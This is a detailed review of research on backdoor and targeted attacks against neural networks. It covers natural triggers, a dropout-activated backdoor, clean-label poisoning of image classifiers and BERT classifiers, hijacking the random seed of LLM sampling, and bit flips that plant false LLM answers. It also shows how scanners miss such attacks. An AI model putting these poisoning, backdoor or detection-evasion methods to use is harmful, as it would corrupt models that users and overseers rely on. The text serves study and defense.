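A backdoor that still works when its trigger varies may also respond to similar objects, as the driving models trained on reflected bicycles responded to reflected motorbikes. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among the most likely to do so.

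The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three volunteers happened to wear ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the model learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

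An attacker can create this effect on purpose by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects, but must then supply even more training data. Adding photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas greatly reduced the accidental activations, though some remained.

### Triggers already in public photographs

Taking thousands of photographs is slow, so Wenger and others looked for pictures that already existed. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* describes how to find objects in public image collections that could serve as triggers if someone changed the labels. Its purpose is to give researchers material for testing defenses, but an attacker could use the same method, which has four steps:

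1. Draw a graph with one point for each kind of object. Connect two points if the objects appear together in enough images (usually at least 15).
2. Look for well-connected objects, which could serve as triggers for many classes. One measure, called betweenness, counts how many of the shortest routes between other objects pass through a given one.
3. Among the objects connected to a candidate, select a group that rarely appear with one another.
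4. Relabel the images that show the trigger with a member of this group as the target class. Leave the images without the trigger under their true labels.

In Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million labelled pictures, jeans work as a trigger for guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels, scarves, skateboards, balloons and horses. Step 3 is needed because if many of the relabelled guitar pictures also contained a scarf, for example, the model might associate the false label with scarves instead of jeans. The researchers excluded people and body parts as triggers because they appear in so many photographs that they would constantly set off the backdoor.

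They then trained models on sets of about ten classes, with roughly 20% of the data poisoned. Trigger accuracy is the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigned to the target class.

| Collection | Training data | Clean accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Poisoned, without step 3 | 58% | 63% |
| Open Images | Poisoned, full method | 72% | 68% |
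| ImageNet | No backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Poisoned, without step 3 | 59% | 71% |
| ImageNet | Poisoned, full method | 70% | 58% |

These backdoors are much weaker than the ones based on sunglasses, and a loss of 7 to 11 points in clean accuracy could reveal them. Jeans in existing photographs vary in colour, size and position, and nobody arranged them to be prominent. The images are unedited, but their labels are false, so a person checking the data could spot a guitar labelled as a horse.

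### Weaknesses nobody planted

An object can act as a trigger even when nobody has tampered with the training images or labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat". They compare this with a model trained on unaltered data, where adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make the model answer "tennis ball".

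Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such weaknesses systematically. They downloaded 56 models with no known tampering in their training: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse program code. They then looked for a natural counterpart to each of 20 published backdoor attacks.

For images, the search starts with a target class t, a few hundred clean pictures x and a family of possible alterations g. A computer adjusts g to minimize

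loss(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (size of the alteration / β)^b

averaged over the pictures. The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered pictures to the target class. The second grows steeply as the alteration approaches the size limit β, because b is greater than 1. The numbers λ and k set how much the size matters. Depending on the attack being imitated, "size" can mean the number of pixels changed, the total change, the largest change to any pixel, or the change in the image's overall style. Tao and colleagues counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the one in the corresponding planted attack.

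Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model they tested. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made a standard ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's verdict from positive to negative on 90% of test reviews.

Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, patch triggers had an average success rate of 88.31%. Reflection-like overlays averaged 79.72%, close to Refool's rates, although nobody had poisoned these models. But the search had computed those overlays for the purpose, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary reflections would work as well. Subtle warping of the image averaged only 31.50%, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this attack has no natural counterpart.

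Three existing scanners found far fewer natural backdoors in the same models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65. All of these were patches, the kind of trigger the scanners were built to find, so the gap mostly reflects the fact that Tao and colleagues searched for a wider range of triggers. Their total also includes some easy cases. One type of trigger replaces half the picture with part of an image from another class, and it succeeded 99.95% of the time. Tao and colleagues call that unsurprising, and a person might also hesitate over such a picture.

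The weaknesses seem to come mainly from the training data. Triggers computed jointly on three CIFAR-10 models usually worked on more than 70% of images against other models trained on the same dataset, even those with a different architecture. The models had probably learned the same superficial cues.

### Where a backdoor ends and a feature begins

Tao and colleagues say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on normal inputs, a single way of altering those inputs sends most of them to the target class, and a person still sees the original class in the altered inputs. The definition covers both planted and natural backdoors because it doesn't depend on how the backdoor arose.

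A universal adversarial perturbation, one small change that fools a model on most inputs, is similar to a natural backdoor. In its usual form, it can cause any wrong answer, and its pixel changes must be too small to notice. A natural backdoor has a target class and may be plainly visible, like a patch or a colour filter. A universal perturbation that sent most images to one chosen class would meet Tao and colleagues' definition of a natural backdoor.

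Planted backdoors differ from natural ones in who can use them. An attacker who plants a backdoor knows its trigger from the start. Tao and colleagues' attacker has to search for one using access to the model and some sample inputs, and anyone else with that access can do the same. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an extreme case of a planted backdoor, in which only someone with a secret key can find the small changes that activate it.

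Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing separates a trigger from any other feature the model has learned. A detector shown the cats in hats has no general reason to flag them, since some real cats wear hats. They therefore propose an assumption of their own, that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure strength as

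s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. A feature is strong if one more example changes the model a lot. Their defense removes the training images that contain the strongest feature.

They justify this by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defense to target the planted one instead. That reasoning works for a user who wants a model that is hard to fool, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a supplier cheated. It may also penalise honest data. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, where a single extra photograph quickly improves accuracy.

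*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite view and treats a backdoor's origin as essential. It argues that natural backdoors are inevitable and not the fault of the model's makers, but that nobody should use a model with a planted one. In one of its examples, an ImageNet model with no planted backdoor classified 78% of hummingbirds as juncos when a small patch resembling a junco's eye and beak appeared in the corner of the image. Any model that tells the two birds apart may have some weakness of this kind.

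### What a detected trigger proves

Finding a trigger shows that a model can be fooled, but not that anyone planted a backdoor. This caused trouble in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a large mixed set. According to Liu, Shen and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. When they let the scanner ABS search for triggers as large as the biggest planted ones, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552.

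False alarms matter more when planted backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have one, and a scanner flags all 10 along with 40% of the others. Then 396 of the 406 flagged models have no planted backdoor.

The same scanners can miss deliberately planted backdoors. Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their face recognition models, and it detected 60% of the backdoors triggered by dot stickers, 10% of those triggered by sunglasses and none of those triggered by bandanas or tattoos. Two filters that look for unusual neuron activity found only 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs. Removing the photographs flagged by one of these filters and retraining lowered the attack's success by less than two percentage points. Faces with and without the objects activated many of the same neurons, which leaves such filters little to detect.

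EX-RAY tests whether a trigger is natural or planted. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity, when swapped between images of the original class and the target class, also swaps the model's answers. It then does the same for images of the original class with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. On models from three TrojAI rounds, this removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it also raised the share of missed planted backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could presumably exploit this by building a trigger from the target class's own features.

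The problem lasted throughout the programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists natural vulnerabilities in clean models among its unexpected lessons and notes that they often led to false positives. These sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) a clean model had received. The teams dealt with this by using statistical techniques and attacking models with patches to probe for natural weaknesses.

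The trigger's origin matters less to a user who only wants a safer model. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on images with freshly computed patch triggers. This cut the success rate of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%. Triggers that replaced half the image still worked every time. Fine-pruning hardly helped, because natural backdoors rely on neurons the model needs to classify clean images.

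To show that someone planted a backdoor, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the poisoned training data or a record of how the model changed. Tao and colleagues' transfer results suggest also trying the trigger on trusted models trained independently on similar data. A trigger that works on those models too is probably natural, but one that doesn't could be either planted or natural, because some natural triggers work on only one family of models.

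## A backdoor set off by dropout

Reflections, sunglasses and patches activate a backdoor only if they appear in the input image. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) built a backdoor that responds instead to a random event inside the network.

### What dropout does

Dropout is a training technique that guards against overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of neurons by setting their outputs to zero, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. The designer chooses the dropout rate, the probability that a given neuron is off. The program divides the remaining outputs by one minus the rate to keep the layer's average output about the same. At a rate of 50%, outputs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 might become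 0.4, 0, 0 and 1.6.

Dropout normally stops once training ends, and the full network makes the predictions (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, *Dropout Attacks*, 2023). Salem and colleagues' attack works only if dropout continues after training.

### Tying an answer to a missing neuron

As in BadNets, the attacker trains the model. The attacker first picks one or more target neurons, then trains on small groups of examples called batches. On most batches, the attacker uses the true labels and ordinary dropout. On a random subset of batches, the attacker switches off the target neurons, leaves the rest of their layer on, and labels every image as the target class. The false labels exist only inside the training program, so a defender who inspects the stored dataset will find nothing wrong with it.

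Salem and colleagues don't analyse what their networks learned, but a simple example shows how dropping one neuron could decide the answer. Suppose a neuron outputs about 1 for every image, and the target class's score includes the terms 30 − 30 × (that output). The two terms cancel while the neuron is on, but when dropout sets its output to 0, the target class gains 30 points and wins.

It is unclear whether ordinary dropout can also switch off the target neurons during training. If it can, the network trains on some correctly labelled batches with those neurons off and learns to classify correctly without them, which works against the backdoor.

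After training, the attacker leaves dropout on at a very low rate, 0.1% in the main experiments. The model then behaves normally until dropout happens to switch off all the target neurons at once.

### The odds of activation

If dropout treats each neuron independently, the probability that one query activates the backdoor is

P = r^N

where r is the dropout rate at prediction and N is the number of target neurons. When the target neurons are in several layers, the layers' probabilities multiply. Two neurons in a layer with a 10% rate and one in a layer with a 1% rate give 0.1² × 0.01, or one activation in 10,000 queries. Over n queries, the chance of at least one activation is 1 − (1 − P)^n.

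| Target neurons | Dropout rate | Chance per query | Queries for an even chance of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | about 7 billion |
| 50 | 10% | 1 in 10^50 | about 7 × 10^49 |

Salem and colleagues warn that real models can deviate from the formula, but their CIFAR-10 results follow it closely. They sent every test image to the model repeatedly and counted a success if any answer was the target class. A tenth of the test images belong to that class, so if those images count as successes, the expected success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × (chance of activation).

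| Queries per image | Chance of activation | Expected success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.4% | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 77.7% | 79.9% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 91.8% | 92.6% | 92% |

The match suggests that the backdoor works almost every time the target neuron drops out. It also means that part of the reported success is not due to the attack. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, which leaves out images from the target class, the figure for 500 queries would be about 40%.

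A run on the MNIST digits supports the same reading. With 100 queries per image, Salem and colleagues report 20% success at the lowest dropout rate they tried, which they give as 0.1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The expected success rate is 18.6% at a dropout rate of 0.1% and 10.9% at 0.01%, so 0.01% is probably a misprint.

### Results after 5,000 queries

The main experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For CelebA, Salem and colleagues reused a set-up from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), which combines three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling) into eight classes. They trained ten models per dataset, each with one target neuron in the second-to-last layer, and submitted every test image 5,000 times.

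| Dataset | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Loss against a clean model | Label consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 100% | 99% | 0.2 points | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 100% | 92% | 0.2 points | 1 |
| CelebA | about 100% | 67% | 1.1 points | 0.78 |

The formula gives a success rate near 100% for 5,000 attempts because it calculates the chance of at least one activation, which is 99.3%. Each attempt still has only a 0.1% chance. Salem and colleagues give a face-recognition login as an example target. If the login locked after five failures, the attacker's chance of getting in would be about 0.5%.

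Label consistency is the share of images that only ever received their usual label or the target class. On CelebA, 22% of images received some other label at least once. Salem and colleagues consider this minor because an image received such a label only 23.4 times in 5,000 queries on average, or less than 0.5% of the time. But the backdoor should activate only about five times in 5,000 queries, so dropout changed labels by accident nearly five times as often as it set off the attack. These accidental changes were probably concentrated in faces the model found hard to classify, because most images never had one.

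The target neuron's position mattered too. When Salem and colleagues moved it one layer earlier in a CIFAR-10 model, the attack still reached 100% success at about 5,000 queries, but the labels were less consistent. They attribute the inconsistency to the later layer's more direct effect on the output.

### The run with 50 target neurons

The backdoor activates by accident less often when more neurons must drop out at once. Salem and colleagues tested this on CelebA with 1, 10, 20 and 50 target neurons, raising the dropout rate to 10%. The model with one target neuron reached full success in under 500 queries, but its label consistency was at most about 35%, and its accuracy was about ten points lower than with 50 target neurons.

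For 50 neurons, the reported success rate is 15% after 5,000 queries. By the formula, the chance of even one activation in that many queries is about 5 in 10^47, so the successes cannot come from all 50 neurons dropping out together.

The most obvious explanation is that about 15% of the test images belonged to the target class. Eight equal classes would have 12.5% each, but *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* describes these classes as highly imbalanced. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) reports that the shares of images with an open mouth and with a smile are each 2 points away from 50%, and that the share with heavy makeup is 11 points away. If the attributes were independent, the eight classes would range from about 9% to 16% of the images. The real range is probably wider, because people often open their mouths when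 they smile. So 15% is a plausible share for the target class, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

Two other effects may have contributed. Dropout at 10% changes some labels at random, and a few of those changes would land on the target class. About five of the 50 target neurons are also off in a typical query, which might push an uncertain image into that class. Running a clean model with the same dropout rate would have shown how many successes would have happened without a backdoor. Salem and colleagues report no such test, so the 15% is not good evidence that a backdoor with 50 target neurons works.

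### Control over training and deployment

While the paper was under review for ICLR 2021, TechTalks' *Triggerless backdoors* (2020) objected that the attacker must control all of training and that few models use dropout at prediction time. Salem replied that most backdoor attacks already assume the attacker trains the model, and that his team wanted to take full advantage of that.

This answers the first objection better than the second. The BadNets trainer only has to hand over the weights, because the backdoor works however the user runs them. The dropout attacker must also influence the deployed settings, because a user who runs the model normally, with dropout off, disables the backdoor without knowing it exists.

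Leaving dropout on is unusual but not proof of an attack. Some engineers do it to estimate uncertainty, using a method called Monte Carlo dropout. They run the same input many times and treat wide variation in the answers as a sign that the model is unsure. A rate of 0.1% would be a strange choice for this, because Salem and colleagues found that the model's scores hardly varied between queries at that rate. A 10% rate would look more ordinary, but a backdoor with one target neuron would then activate on a tenth of queries. An engineer who ran each image 100 times would see about ten answers in the same class, whatever the image showed.

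### Activation by accident

Anyone's query can set off the backdoor. If it activates once per 1,000 queries, a service that handles a million queries a day would give the attacker's answer about 1,000 times a day, nearly always to someone other than the attacker. The attacker usually gains nothing from these errors. The errors lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss them, but someone who examined them individually might notice that the same class kept appearing.

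Salem told The Daily Swig, in *New attack bypasses most of the current defense methods*, that the attacker controls how often the backdoor activates by choosing the dropout rate and the number of target neurons. But making accidental activations rarer also makes the attacker wait longer for the backdoor to activate. Because dropout selects a new random set of neurons for each query, the attacker can't make the model misclassify a chosen photograph every time.

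### Fixing the random seed

Salem and colleagues describe a more advanced attacker who can predict when the backdoor will activate. Software usually makes random choices with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. An attacker who sets the seed and counts the model's queries therefore knows when the target neurons will next drop out, and needs only one well-timed query to activate the backdoor.

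The attacker could also use the count against another user, by sending queries until the next one is due to activate the backdoor and then letting the victim send that query. Salem and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack.

Both versions require an exact count of everyone's queries, and restarting the model with a new seed would ruin the attack. TechTalks points out that the attacker would have to host the model rather than publish it for download, and would be easy to identify once someone noticed the backdoor.

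A host also has simpler options, such as changing the model's answers directly with a few lines of code. The dropout backdoor is easier to hide, because the deployed code contains no rule that favours anyone and a wrong answer looks like bad luck. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about attacks on dropout during training, where a cloud provider could blame chance and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise.

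### What a defender could test

Salem and colleagues argue that their attack bypasses existing defenses because those defenses look for triggers on the input. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the image. STRIP blends a suspicious image with several others and flags it if the model's answer stays the same, since a trigger would survive the blending. Their backdoor is set off by a random event inside the model, so either method has little to detect. The argument is reasonable, but Salem and colleagues did not run the defenses.

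Tests designed for this attack look fairly easy to run. If the backdoor has one target neuron, a defender could raise the dropout rate and query a few images repeatedly. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 100% of the time within 100 queries at a dropout rate of 10%, so a defender would need no more queries than that to expose the backdoor. A defender with access to the weights could also switch off one neuron at a time and check whether all the answers moved to one class. Neither test would reliably find a backdoor with many target neurons, because there are too many combinations to try, but such a backdoor would also almost never activate by chance.

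### Later attacks on randomness

Later researchers gave the attacker control over the random choices. In work by Yuan and colleagues, the attacker selects which neurons drop out during training while keeping to the correct dropout rate. One version drops the neurons with the largest outputs, which reduced accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 10–12%, about the level of guessing. Another drops as much of the signal from one class as possible, so that the finished model almost never predicts that class. These attacks damage the model but leave no hidden condition for the attacker to use later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that an attacker who manipulates the randomness in training can also plant a real backdoor, even if the user can verify that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm.

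Language models make random choices when predicting, even without dropout. They compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and use a random number to select one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, any number between 0.5 and 0.8 selects the second. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires first compromising the software that supplies these numbers. The attacker can then replace each number with one that selects the desired token. The attack produced exactly the intended text in 538 of 540 trials on the small model GPT-2, and in every trial on four larger models of up to 7 billion parameters.

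The attack leaves the weights, the user's input and the model's probabilities unchanged, so You, Yang and colleagues call it undetectable. That seems too strong. Inspecting the installed software could reveal the altered code, and a run of tokens to which the model gave low probabilities would look suspicious to anyone who checked.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to image generators, which turn random noise into a picture. An attacker who supplies fixed noise can reproduce a chosen picture exactly if the user types the prompt the attacker expected. With other prompts, the results resembled the chosen picture only somewhat more than expected by chance.

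Both papers propose taking random numbers from a hardware device that measures quantum effects. With this defense, the language-model attack failed in all 100 trials. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* rejects cryptographically secure software generators as a defense because the attacker can replace the whole software module, but the same attacker might also be able to replace the module that reads the quantum device.

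Statistical tests of the random numbers are not a dependable safeguard either. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input to certify how much someone could alter the input without changing the answer. Changing one bit in every 64 produced by the random number generator distorted the certified robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the generator still passed NIST's standard randomness tests.

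## Changing the answer on one chosen input

An attacker using the dropout backdoor cannot choose which photograph the model gets wrong. Other attacks target one input chosen in advance, and they suit an attacker who cannot alter that input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, but it can influence what the filter learns by sending its own messages to people whose mail becomes training data.

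### Poison frogs

The crudest method would be to put the chosen input in the training set with a false label. Shafahi and colleagues assume that someone checks the labels, so their attacker uses clean-label poisoning. The attacker takes an image b that really belongs to the target class and alters it slightly, until the network represents it internally in almost the same way as the chosen image t. The altered image, p, is the x that minimizes

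‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of outputs from the network's second-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the chosen image in this internal space. The second keeps it looking like b, and β sets the balance.

Suppose the chosen image is a fish and the target class is "dog". A person sees the poison as a dog and labels it correctly, but the network places it among the fish. To fit the label, training shifts the boundary between the classes until the poison is on the dog side. The chosen fish lies right beside the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too.

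Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus a single poison. They ran the attack 1,099 times, once for each test image, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The conditions were favourable because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than images to fit (1,801), so it could fit even a very odd example. The attacker also has to know the network that computes f, which is realistic when the victim builds on a published one.

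A single poison failed when the whole network was retrained, because the early layers adjusted and moved the poison's representation back among its own class, while the chosen image's representation stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues then used about 50 poisons made from different images, each blended with the chosen image at 30% opacity. The network could not easily separate all of them from the chosen image, so training moved its representation along with theirs across a decision boundary that hardly changed. About 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. Attempts to get an airplane classified as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for random airplanes and 70% of the time for the 50 airplanes that the network classified with the least confidence.

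Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, later made poisons that work on networks the attacker has not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first success in the harder case of deep networks trained from scratch, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had started from trained weights.

### Poisoned sentences

A sentence can't be nudged by a fraction of a pixel. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, replaced words with near-synonyms instead. Their victim is a text classifier built on BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The attack has four steps:

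1. Among training sentences of the target class, find the 300 that BERT represents most similarly to the chosen sentence.
2. For each word in them, list up to 60 replacements that BERT finds plausible in context, and discard antonyms.
3. Make variants with one replaced word each, then repeatedly combine pairs of variants, favouring those closest to the chosen sentence.
4. Keep the closest results that still read fluently and mean roughly the same, and add them to the training data under their original labels.

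Rewording one film review reduced its distance from the chosen sentence from 284.5 to 17.8, which put it closer than any genuine training example. The changes included replacing "comedy genre" with "sitcom category" and "Seattle" with "Vancouver" in the film title *Sleepless in Seattle*.

The success rate here is the share of 300 attempts in which the model misclassified the chosen sentence. These are the results for the smaller of two BERT models:

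| Task | Attack success | Clean accuracy (honest model → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98.0% | 92.3% → 89.7% |
| Offensive posts | 99.0% | 84.1% → 83.1% |
| News topics | 92.8% | 93.6% → 92.5% |

For film reviews, about 40 poisoned sentences were enough. Human annotators judged 99% to 100% of their labels correct, compared with 71% to 80% for an attack that inserts rare words and changes labels.

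Two of Gan and colleagues' choices helped the attacker. They kept BERT's weights fixed while training on the poisoned data, which is the easy case in the frog experiments. They also tuned the victim's learning rate to get a high success rate, but an attacker who only supplies data would not control that setting.

Defenses that rewrite the input had limited effect. ONION, which removes words that make a sentence unnatural, left the attack's success rate at 98% because the chosen sentence contains no inserted word. Translating the sentence into German and back lowered the rate to 88%, and paraphrasing it into a fixed grammatical form lowered it to 76%.

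### Flipping bits for one image

In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) attack a model that has already been trained, when it is too late for poisoning. Their attacker has white-box access, knows where the weights are in memory, and has a few hundred ordinary images for checking side effects. The paper assumes that the attacker can flip any bit and does not test the attack with real memory faults.

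The attack changes only the last-layer weights that produce the scores of two classes, the image's true class and the target class. Suppose one bit flip raises a target-class weight by 0.64. If the feature that this weight multiplies has a value of 5 for the chosen image, the image's target-class score rises by 3.2. If the feature's value is 0.1 for most other images, their target-class scores rise by only 0.064. The attacker therefore looks for weights on features that are large for the chosen image and small for other images.

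Bai and colleagues write the search as

minimize L₁(b̂) + λL₂(b̂), where every entry of b̂ is 0 or 1 and ‖b̂ − b‖² ≤ k

Here b holds the original bits of those weights and b̂ the altered ones. Since every entry is 0 or 1, the squared distance between them is simply the number of flips, which may not exceed k. L₂ is the usual classification loss on the attacker's ordinary images, and λ sets how much it counts. L₁ covers the chosen image:

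L₁ = max(m − p_t + δ, 0) + max(p_s − m + δ, 0)

The scores of the target class and the true class after the flips are p_t and p_s, and m is the highest score before the flips among all classes except the true one. L₁ is zero when p_t is at least the margin δ above m and p_s is at least δ below m.

In a ResNet-18 network, the two classes have 1,024 weights, or 8,192 bits at 8 bits each, which is far too many to try every combination. Standard training methods can't choose the bits directly because they need values that change smoothly. Bai and colleagues let each bit take any value but impose two conditions that only 0s and 1s can satisfy together. With two bits, the first condition confines the solution to a square with corners at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The second confines it to the circle through those corners, which touches the square nowhere else. With thousands of bits, the square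 becomes a cube in many dimensions and the circle becomes a sphere. An algorithm called ADMM keeps a separate copy of the solution for each condition and gradually forces the copies to match. It isn't guaranteed to find the best answer, but it worked well in practice.

The attack succeeded on all 1,000 images tried in each of these settings:

| Model | Average flips | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
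| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 5.57 | 92.16% → 88.20% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 6.26 | 92.61% → 85.91% |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 7.37 | 69.50% → 69.41% |
| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 69.89 | 73.31% → 73.28% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the ImageNet attacks' side effects. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that stopped recognising one of them altogether would lose at most 0.1 percentage points. The drop of only 0.09 points is therefore consistent with heavy damage to the true class. The damage is visible on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

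In the extended paper *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggest an intrusion detector as a possible target, since an attacker may need it to misjudge only one input. They expected that changing the answer on a single input would take few flips. On one ImageNet model, it took 7.37 flips on average, while their version with a trigger took 3.4 and succeeded on 95.63% of images carrying the trigger. This is probably because the attacker can design the trigger to suit the flipped bits but cannot change the chosen image.

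### A model released one flip from the error

Even seven flips may be more than an attacker can make in practice. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* that a leading Rowhammer tool can flip only one bit in each 4-kilobyte stretch of memory. The 1,024 weights that Bai and colleagues' attack can alter take up about 1 kilobyte, so several flips among them would often be impossible.

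Dong and colleagues get round this with an attacker who also trains the model, perhaps an employee or someone who publishes models for download. The attacker starts from an ordinary model and prepares two versions of it, one to release and one to create later by flipping bits. The search minimizes

L_b + λ₁(L_m + L_i) + λ₂‖b − b̂‖²

L_b keeps both versions accurate on ordinary images. L_m makes the flipped version assign the chosen image to the target class, and L_i makes the released version classify it correctly. The last term counts the bits that differ between the two versions, so training produces a released model that is only a few bit flips away from misclassifying the chosen image.

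The table compares this with Bai and colleagues' method, which Dong and colleagues ran on the ordinary models. All are 8-bit.

| Model | Flips, ordinary model | Flips, released model | Accuracy (ordinary → flipped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.16 | 1.17 | 95.37% → 92.06% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 32.89 | 1.04 | 93.64% → 89.03% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 6.85 | 1.02 | 73.14% → 72.89% |
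| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 90.87 | 1.15 | 74.16% → 74.09% |

The new attack succeeded on at least 99.5% of 1,000 chosen images in every setting. The number of flips depends heavily on the model. The older method took 73 flips here on CIFAR-10 (first column), but fewer than six in Bai and colleagues' own test with a different ResNet. Dong and colleagues counted the bits that differed between two stored models and did not flip any in hardware.

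The released model passes inspection because it behaves correctly until a bit is flipped. It even classifies the chosen image correctly. DF-TND, a detector that searches a model for signs of a backdoor, flagged none of 100 released models in any of eight settings. It is better to check the model after the flip. One flip reduced the accuracy of the released VGG-16 model from 92.43% to 89.03%, so repeating the accuracy test on the running model might reveal the change.

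Fine-tuning before deployment also weakens the attack. After Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 models on 128 clean images, the prepared flips worked only 21% to 51% of the time. But the models were still unusually fragile. An attacker who could read the new weights and search again needed 1 to 17 flips on average, depending on the model and the search method.

The attack quickly becomes easy to notice as more images are chosen. Misclassifying four images at once took about six bit flips and lowered accuracy to 75.59%.

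### False answers from language models

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, extended the idea to language models. They chose two questions, one asking for the first US president and the other for the world's highest mountain. The false answer to the first was John Adams or William Henry Harrison, depending on the model, and the false answer to the second was Mount Chimborazo.

The attack selects one flip at a time. It first measures how unlikely the model finds the false answer:

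L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ)

The sum covers only the N tokens that make up the false answer's keywords, and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives each of them. The attack then lists the 100 flips that should reduce L most, leaving out any that would push a weight beyond the range already found in its layer. It tries each one and scores it:

score = relative fall in L − relative loss of performance on unrelated text

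The second term protects the model's answers to other prompts, using either MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, or passages from Wikipedia. The paper describes choosing the flip with the lowest score, but by its formula a good flip has a high score. The attack samples also include two similar questions for each chosen one, paired with the model's original answers. The process repeats until the model gives the false answers or the count reaches 50.

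The main experiments altered only the last layer. Each cell gives the 8-bit result first and the 16-bit result second, and the last three columns are test scores after the attack:

| Model | Flips | Reading (DROP) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 / 3 | 76% / 71% | 81% / 85% | 48% / 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 / 7 | 62% / 67% | 65% / 68% | 52% / 51% |
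| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 / 14 | 56% / 54% | 65% / 75% | 36% / 37% |

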